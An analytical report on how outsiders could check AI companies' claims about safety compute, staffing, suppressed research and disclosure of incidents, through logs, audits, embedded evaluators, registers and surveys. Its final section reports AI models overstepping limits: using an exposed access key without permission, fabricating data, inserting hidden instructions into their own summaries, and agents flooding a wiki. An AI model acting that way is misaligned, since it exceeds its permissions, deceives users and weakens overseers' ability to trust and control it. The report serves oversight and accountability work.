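These researchers may have lacked chips or been restricted in what they could publish, even though they did not specifically complain about either. Someone who fears that AI could kill everyone is unlikely to focus on a GPU budget in a resignation post, and may still have to keep that budget confidential after leaving.

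## Checking a claim about compute and staff

AI companies probably already hold most of the records that would settle a dispute about compute. On a large cluster, a program called a scheduler assigns jobs to chips and logs who submitted each job, how long it waited, how many chips it used and when it stopped. An auditor could use the log to calculate how much compute a safety team used in any week, but would need other records to find out what the team had asked for and why it got less.

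### The records an auditor needs

| Record | Complaint it can test | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-scheduling logs | The team got less compute than the company promised | They leave out experiments that the team never ran |
| Project labels | The company counted other work as safety | Someone can change a label after the job has run |
| Budgets | The company cut the team's allocation | A team may not be able to use all the chips in its budget |
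| Requests, with outcomes and reasons | Executives refused the team more often than others | A refusal in conversation may leave no record |
| Staff assignments | The team lost people or could not hire | Someone can belong to a safety team while working on a product launch |

A team's compute budget can differ from the usage recorded in the logs. Suppose a safety team has a budget of 500 GPUs, but its jobs have low priority, so the scheduler stops them whenever a more urgent job needs the chips. If the team averages 200 GPUs over the quarter, an executive could say that the company gave it 500 while a researcher says that it got 200, and both would be telling the truth.

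The log may not record what a job was for, so the share of compute counted as safety depends on how the company labels its projects. Suppose safety projects use 6% of research compute, and a project that trains models to follow instructions uses another 4%. Labeling that project as safety raises the share to 10% without changing how any compute is used. To detect this, an auditor would need the label each job had on the day it ran and a fixed rule for classifying work with more than one purpose.

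The auditor would also have to read the code and plans for some jobs to see whether their labels fit. It would be better to check every very large job and sample the rest than to choose all the jobs at random, because a few training runs can use most of a company's compute. If 20 of 10,000 jobs were such runs, a random sample of 200 jobs would miss all 20 about two times in three.

A company could also report a week that makes it look good. Suppose safety teams use 2% of research compute for 48 weeks of the year and 20% in the four weeks when they test new models before release. If total compute is constant, the average is about 3.4%, but a report on one of the testing weeks would show 20%. An auditor with the logs could calculate the share for the whole year. If the company will only allow a sample, the auditor should wait until a week has ended before selecting it, so that nobody can prepare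 for it.

To check a complaint about staffing, the auditor needs a history of who worked on what, because a headcount on one day wouldn't show whether people arrived for an announcement and left a month later. For the more than 100 people Anthropic said it was moving in November, monthly assignments would show how many joined alignment teams, how many joined security teams and how long they stayed. The auditor would also need lists of the posts each team asked to fill and the posts executives approved.

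### Why a count of refusals needs a comparison

If executives refuse most requests from every team, a safety team that has had 20 of its 30 requests refused has been treated much like the others, though it may feel that executives are against it. In a hypothetical company, other teams made 300 requests in a year and executives granted 120 of them, or 40%.

| | Requests | Granted | Share granted | Chance of so few grants |
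|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other teams | 300 | 120 | 40% | – |
| Safety team, case A | 30 | 10 | 33% | 29% |
| Safety team, case B | 30 | 3 | 10% | 0.03% |

The last column assumes that each of the safety team's 30 requests independently had a 40% chance of success. The team could then expect 12 grants, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 (√(30 × 0.4 × 0.6)). Ten grants is within one standard deviation of that, and a team treated like the others would get ten or fewer in about three years out of ten. It would get three or fewer only about once in 3,200 years, so chance is a poor explanation for case B.

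Case A does not prove that executives treated the team fairly, because 30 requests are too few to reveal a moderate bias. Suppose executives gave safety requests only a 30% chance of approval. An auditor looking for a result that would occur less than 5% of the time under fair treatment would need to see seven or fewer approvals, and would miss the bias in about 72% of years. Records from several years or several safety teams would make the bias easier to detect.

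The size of the requests can explain even a large gap in approval rates. Suppose executives granted 110 of the other teams' 200 small requests (55%) and 10 of their 100 large ones (10%). If all 30 of the safety team's requests were large and executives granted three, its approval rate would match the other teams' rate for large requests.

The share of requests approved can also hide a shortage when requests differ in size. In case A, the ten successful requests might have been for 1,000 GPU-hours each and the twenty refused ones for 50,000 each. The team would then have received a third of its requests but only about 1% of the compute it asked for. An auditor should therefore compare requests of similar size and count GPU-hours as well as decisions. The auditor should also record approvals for half the requested amount separately.

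The calculation is also valid only if the decisions were independent, and such decisions seldom are. A project may need three requests that succeed or fail together, or a team may resubmit a refused request the next quarter. If case B's 30 requests belonged to ten projects with three requests each, the team had one success in ten decisions. With a 40% chance for each project, one success or none would happen about 5% of the time, so chance is a far more plausible explanation than the figure of one in 3,200 suggests.

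If a gap remains after these adjustments, it may still reflect differences in the quality of the requests. Outside scientists could rate a sample of proposals without knowing which team had written them or whether executives had approved them. If the safety proposals were rated as highly as the others but were still refused more often, poor science would not explain the refusals. The reasons executives wrote down at the time might then show why they refused the safety proposals.

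### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders, known as embedded evaluators, work inside their offices, where they might be able to see such records. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

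By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced seven arrangements with six organisations. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out Anthropic's terms, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four assessors the company announced on 16 November.

| Company | Assessor | Task | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
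| Anthropic | METR | Assessing risks, incidents and the company's practices | Employee-like access for six people; publishes without approval, subject to redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture | Testing models and whether they behave as intended | Early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR |
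| OpenAI | Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two reports, subject to redactions |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | The quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December; a report, subject to redactions |
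| OpenAI | Goodfire, an interpretability company | Analysing what happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will also publish some findings |

None of these tasks includes checking how a company divides compute between safety and capability work, or how it responds to its researchers' requests. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest. METR's staff have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information that is too commercially sensitive to publish, and presents access for evaluators as the alternative. METR may therefore be able to see compute records but not publish them.

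METR has already worked at Anthropic under similar limits, in a separate project that began before the September promise. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The records they reviewed included data on training compute and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, ETV Bharat reported.

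A conclusion could help in a dispute about safety compute even if the underlying data stayed private. Anthropic has published its 6% estimate, so METR could confirm or correct it without revealing how many chips the company has. METR could also publish the share of requests that executives granted to safety teams and to other research teams, since a competitor would learn very little from two percentages. As of 5 November, METR had not listed any such study among its updates.

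OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they may see more than the parties first agreed. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

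Transluce will publish what it asked to see, what OpenAI declined to show it and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Nobody publishes a similar record of compute requests from OpenAI's own safety teams.

Employees may find it hard to bring complaints to the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the organisation's access as scoped. Apollo can interview only authorised employees selected by OpenAI, though it may suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

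A researcher who is not on the approved list therefore cannot tell Apollo in confidence that an executive refused to give her team chips. Even if an approved employee told Apollo this, Apollo could publish it only after establishing it independently or getting a formal statement from OpenAI, though it could disclose that OpenAI had declined to give one. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also criticised the lack of access to OpenAI's Slack, where an assessor might find requests and refusals that never reached a formal system.

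In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, such as the 2023 compute pledge. OpenAI replied to its critics that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

The right to publish was in dispute before the companies settled these terms. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

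Payment matters too, because an auditor may hesitate to embarrass a client. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, and METR took none from Anthropic for its study of research speed. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and already runs a joint business group with the firm, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Faculty's assessors may be candid, but an outsider who doubts Anthropic's compute figures would have less reason to trust confirmation from Faculty than from METR.

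### What audits and existing law would reveal

The companies chose these evaluators and can end the arrangements, but audits required by law would be harder to avoid. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California adopted an auditing law in 2026. Whether these audits cover compute depends on what the auditor must check the company against.

An auditor who checks a company only against its published safety procedures could approve one that gives safety 1% of its compute, as long as the procedures don't specify a share. Suppose the procedures require a test of how each new model behaves when it detects no sign of being tested, but the safety team gets only half the GPU-hours it needs. An auditor who checks only whether the test took place will find that it did. The auditor would discover the shortage only if they also had to judge whether the test was adequate.

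Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, now leads an auditing organisation called AVERI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's framework, *Frontier AI Auditing*, defines four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. For compute, a single sample week would give the weaker kind of assurance, while continuous access to the logs, with labels fixed in advance, would come closer to the stronger kind.

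Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security commits them to providing appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and compute, to the people responsible for managing systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The code also calls for teams that evaluate models to have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, which the team in the last example lacked.

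The code does not set a percentage. A company whose safety teams use 2% of its compute could comply if that covers the necessary work, while one with more dangerous models could fall short at 10%. Long-term research, such as Superalignment's work on AI that did not yet exist, may also fall outside these commitments, since they concern the risks of models that a company is developing or selling.

The EU's AI Office has had the power to demand documents from these companies since August 2026. If it suspected that an evaluation team lacked resources, it could ask for budgets and records of refused requests. But the public might not see them, because the office has to protect trade secrets.

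A lawsuit might make more information public. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other. Records of what safety teams requested and what executives refused would bear directly on that allegation, though a settlement before trial could keep them private.

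### Minimum compute shares

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, has proposed minimum compute shares, which would require a company to devote at least a set fraction of its compute to safety. An enforceable minimum would need the definitions that OpenAI's pledge lacked. It would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of devoting compute to safety. A company that voluntarily gives safety 10% of its compute has fewer chips for its next model than a rival that gives 2%, but a common minimum would apply to both.

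The most serious objection is that a quota rewards the use of chips, whether or not anyone learns anything from it. If the minimum is 10% of research compute and a company's safety teams use 6%, the easiest way to comply would be to repeat existing tests. Doing ten times as many runs of each test reduces the random error to about a third (1/√10), which helps when a result is close but wastes compute when it is already clear. A team that learned to run its tests on a tenth of the chips could also put the company in breach of the rule.

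A compute quota could also leave a team short of people. Executives could meet it by giving ten researchers more chips than they can use while refusing to hire colleagues who would design better experiments.

A regulator could avoid some of this waste by requiring companies to reserve chips for safety research rather than to use a set amount. Safety researchers would have first claim on 10% of research compute, and other teams could borrow whatever they left idle. If safety tests became more efficient, other teams could use the freed chips without the company breaking the rule. If safety teams used only 6%, the request records would show whether they had asked for more and been turned down by executives. Companies would still have an incentive to label capability projects as safety research to let them use the reserved chips, so an auditor would have to check the largest projects with that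 label.

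## Checking a claim about permission to publish

Outsiders can easily count a company's published papers. Two studies have done this for safety research, and their totals differ widely because they used different search methods.

### Counts of safety papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on technical safety that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read through the companies' websites and searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving how people's feedback trains a model, 19 about interpretability and 9 about safety evaluations. None was about controlling a model that its developer cannot trust.

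A search like this can easily miss papers. Delaney and colleagues left some out of their first version because of an error in their code, which they later corrected. The first-author rule would also exclude a paper like *Stochastic Parrots*, whose first author worked at a university, unless the company listed it on its own website.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues searched more widely, covering January 2020 to March 2025 and adding Microsoft, Meta and six American universities. They combined a research database with papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, and used an OpenAI model to help classify the papers. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI, they counted 1,178 as safety and reliability research, 383 of them from companies. This category included research on bias and harm from products already in use.

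They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to particular risks. The table gives their counts for four subjects, and each count as a share of all generative AI papers from that group. A paper written half by company staff counts as half a company paper.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medical settings | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
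| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives steer companies away from studying harm caused by their own products. The first two rows fit that argument. But companies devoted about the same share of their papers to persuasion and addictive features as universities did, and twice the share to hallucinations, which embarrass the companies that sell the models. The last row may not be a sign of candour, though, because a keyword search can't distinguish a paper that exposes a fault from one that announces a fix.

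None of these numbers measures how many papers a company withheld. If two companies each publish 40 safety papers in a year, one may have had 42 finished drafts and the other 70. A fall in the count is also ambiguous. Strauss and colleagues found that publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may have been holding back papers for competitive reasons, but also that it had shifted from pure research towards its Gemini product.

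Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out unpublished work may be a significant limitation. They expected research on making models robust to attack to be especially likely to stay private, because attackers could learn from it. A company with few papers on the subject may therefore be neglecting it or working on it without publishing.

### Tests for selective publication

A better test is whether drafts that would hurt the company take longer to publish than drafts that would not, as they should if reviewers hold back unwelcome results. The company's records would give the date of each draft, and an outsider can roughly guess it from the newest model the paper tests. The main confounder is security, since a paper on a flaw may have to wait for a fix. DeepMind's embargo on strategic papers could also delay both welcome and unwelcome results.

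A calculation of publication delays has to include the papers a company refused to publish. Suppose a company's researchers write ten unwelcome papers. Six come out after three months and four never come out. The average delay for the published papers is three months, which may be no longer than for any other paper.

Approval rates would reveal those refusals. In a hypothetical company, reviewers approve 95 of 100 drafts with welcome findings and 12 of 20 with unwelcome ones. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but the unwelcome drafts might have contained more dangerous details or weaker science. Comparing approval rates by topic has a similar problem, because research that uses people's private conversations will meet more legal objections whatever it finds.

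Comparing drafts that used the same method but got opposite results would remove much of this uncertainty. A test of Gemini against GPT-4 reveals about as much technical information whichever model wins, so if DeepMind regularly approved the comparisons Gemini won and blocked the ones it lost, trade secrets and security would not explain the difference. The Financial Times reported only one blocked comparison, which is not enough to establish a pattern.

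An auditor could also compare each draft with the published version, as Reuters did for Google's paper on recommendation systems. Some changes would be ordinary revision, since authors change their minds and conference referees ask for corrections. Dated comments would show who requested each change, so the auditor could count how many of the company's changes made its products look better. Honest company reviewers should sometimes find that a draft was too kind to the products. If 18 of 20 changes favoured the company, the most plausible innocent explanation would be that the authors tended to exaggerate faults.

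Researchers who leave a company may publish work that they could not publish before, as Gebru did. The article David Robinson wrote after resigning from OpenAI is a weaker example. According to *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, on the blog thezvi, he had led the writing of the company's safety reports, but his article was about safety culture. It shows that he spoke more freely after leaving, but not that OpenAI had blocked a result.

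Researchers may change subjects after leaving a company because they have new interests and a new employer. Silence after leaving is also hard to interpret, because the data usually stay with the old employer. The most informative case would be a researcher who repeats an old experiment on a publicly available model and gets a result that the company never published.

### Registering studies in advance

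Medicine has a similar problem. A drug company that runs ten trials and publishes only the three successful ones makes its drug look better than it is. Leading medical journals therefore refuse to publish a trial unless its sponsor entered it in a public register before enrolling the first patient. US law also requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results, generally within a year of finishing.

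Each entry lists what the trial will measure, in how many patients, and when it should end. If that date passes with no result, anyone can see which trial is missing and ask about it. The entry also makes it harder to change the question afterwards. For example, a sponsor that planned to measure deaths can't report only blood pressure without readers noticing.

A missing result does not necessarily mean a bad one, since clinical trials also stop for lack of patients or money. But with the register, people who suspect that results are being withheld can ask about a particular study. Strauss and colleagues point out that AI development has no equivalent of the independent testing and mandatory disclosure that apply to pharmaceuticals.

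AI researchers may try dozens of small ideas in a month, so a register of every one would be useless. A company could instead require an entry only once a study has its own compute budget, uses customers' records, or tests a model that the company sells or plans to release. Small pilots could still go unrecorded, as could studies that managers discouraged before anyone proposed them. Cunningham's colleagues may have been complaining partly about that kind of discouragement.

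The register would need roughly these fields:

| Field | Purpose | Who sees it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Number and date of entry | Shows that the entry came before the results | Everyone |
| Question and main measure | Makes later changes visible | Everyone in general terms, an auditor in full |
| Models, data and compute | Lets an auditor match the study to usage logs | Auditor |
| Conditions for stopping early | Allows a check on a later claim that the study failed | Auditor |
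| Expected end date and status | Shows which studies are overdue | Everyone |
| Short statement of the result | Shows whether unwelcome results disappear more often | Auditor |
| Review decisions, with dates, names and reasons | Shows who delayed, changed or refused a paper | Auditor, with yearly totals for everyone |
| Paper or public summary | Completes the entry | Everyone |

The company could keep an entry private and still prove later that the text had not changed. It would publish a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from the text. Changing one word would produce a different string. If the company added some random characters to the text before calculating the string, nobody could recover the text from it. When the company released the entry and the random characters, anyone could run the formula again and check that the strings matched.

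A fingerprint cannot show that the company registered every study. To check this, the auditor would have to search the chip-scheduling logs for large jobs with no register number.

Some details would have to stay secret for longer. A public summary could state that a team had tested whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, and that the government had the full results. It would leave out the questions and answers. Strauss and colleagues propose a similar system for records of AI products in use. Verified academics would get small samples, accredited auditors would get more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest.

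The company should also have to justify what it removes. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, quoted on thezvi, is a useful model. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Someone would still have to read the unredacted text to judge whether a request is really about confidentiality.

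### Project Mercury and the courts

A lawsuit can reveal a study that its sponsor never registered or published. An example from social media research is Project Mercury, in which Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to examine what happened when people deactivated Facebook. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta's documents stated that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

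The documents came from a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other platforms. Firstpost's *What was Project Mercury that Meta quietly shut down* reports that the unredacted filings became public on 21 November 2025. According to The National (2025), the filings allege that Meta stopped further work and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. HackerNoon, summarising a Reuters report, adds that one employee privately insisted the evidence was valid.

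Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because the method failed. In posts quoted by Legal Reader, he said the study was meant to overcome expectation effects and began with a pilot to test whether its method could do so.

An expectation effect occurs when people feel better because they expect to. Someone who has read that Facebook causes depression may report feeling happier after a week without it, even if Facebook had done no harm. This person knows what has changed, unlike a patient who receives a dummy pill. Meta's internal remark about the media may have been a clumsy description of this problem, or Meta may have used the problem as a convenient reason to drop an unwelcome result.

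The pilot's full data might help to distinguish the two. If people who expected no benefit improved as much as those who expected one, expectation would be a poor explanation. If Meta had stated in a register entry in 2020 which pilot result would end the study, outsiders could now check whether it got that result.

The case shows that court disclosure can uncover a study, an internal argument about it and a reason for stopping it, none of which would appear in a count of papers. But the public learned of the study five years late and only because someone sued. The plaintiffs chose the passages that helped them, and Meta disputes their claim that the evidence was causal. Companies that have been through such a case may also put fewer of their reasons in writing.

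### Anonymous staff surveys

A survey could reach people who never sue or speak to a journalist, including those who gave up on a paper before review. It should ask about events rather than feelings, such as whether in the past year a reviewer delayed, altered or refused one of the researcher's safety papers for a reason other than science, privacy or security. It should also ask for a rough description of the paper, because eight co-authors reporting the same refusal would otherwise look like eight refusals.

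If many researchers don't answer a survey, its result can be almost meaningless. If 40 of a company's 100 safety researchers reply and 20 report interference, the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Researchers with a grievance may be more eager than their colleagues to reply, or more afraid to.

At OpenAI, the October dismissals could distort survey answers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni described former colleagues as afraid to speak. If a survey after October 2026 found fewer complaints than an earlier one, publication review might have improved, or staff might have become more careful. An anonymous form does little to reassure someone on a team of six, because their answers could still identify them.

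A survey can protect respondents by adding chance to their answers. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so a "yes" reveals little about any individual. If 60% of the answers are "yes", about 50 percentage points come from the coin and the other 10 come from the half who told the truth, so the true rate is about 20%. The added chance makes this estimate less precise. With 100 replies, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way, which makes the method useless for a single small team.

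An outside organisation would have to run the survey, since few people would report their managers on a form those managers control. Even then, the survey could only estimate how often researchers believe that reviewers interfered. Someone would still need to read the drafts and comments to check whether the researchers were right.

### OpenAI's reports on model behaviour

OpenAI has promised to report regularly on models doing things their users or developers had not intended. On 16 September 2026, it released six such reports, together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and less frequent than ideal, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often waited until it could put several cases in one report or add them to the safety report for a new model.

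Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a reporting framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

The six reports include details that a company protecting its image might have wanted to leave out. In one case, a model used an exposed access key without permission while looking for a county's earnings figures, then invented the figures when it couldn't get them. In another, an unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into its own working summaries, and OpenAI found 27 of them.

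OpenAI discovered the altered summaries on 9 August, 38 days before publication, and at least three other cases on 25 May, 114 days before, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that, under the new framework, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. There is no deadline for complex cases, which include those where OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, so the most serious incidents could take the longest to publish.

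OpenAI's staff decide what enters the reports. Any employee may flag a case for disclosure. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. ITPro reports that technical staff decide whether to publish. These people are well placed to understand the incidents, but an incident may embarrass their employer. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

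Until it does, outsiders could learn more from a few totals than from more examples. OpenAI could publish how many cases employees flagged, how many it rejected and why, and how long each unresolved case had been waiting. An assessor could read a sample of the rejected cases. Without totals, outsiders cannot tell whether the six reports cover nearly every flagged case or a small selection, and OpenAI itself warns that they do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

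Outsiders can also check OpenAI's reports against incidents they find independently. Suppose OpenAI reports 30 incidents in a year and outsiders find 10, 6 of which are also in OpenAI's reports. That suggests the reports cover about 60% of incidents, or 30 out of roughly 50. This estimate assumes that outsiders are equally likely to find any incident, but they are far more likely to find posts on a public wiki than a false summary inside OpenAI's systems. The wiki episode shows that OpenAI left out at least one incident before the framework existed, but one episode isn't enough to estimate how many others it left out.

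The framework also covers only how models behave. A study of layoffs, an unflattering comparison with a rival's model or a paper on a new alignment method would still go through ordinary pre-publication review. An employee's right to request disclosure of an incident would not help the researchers there.
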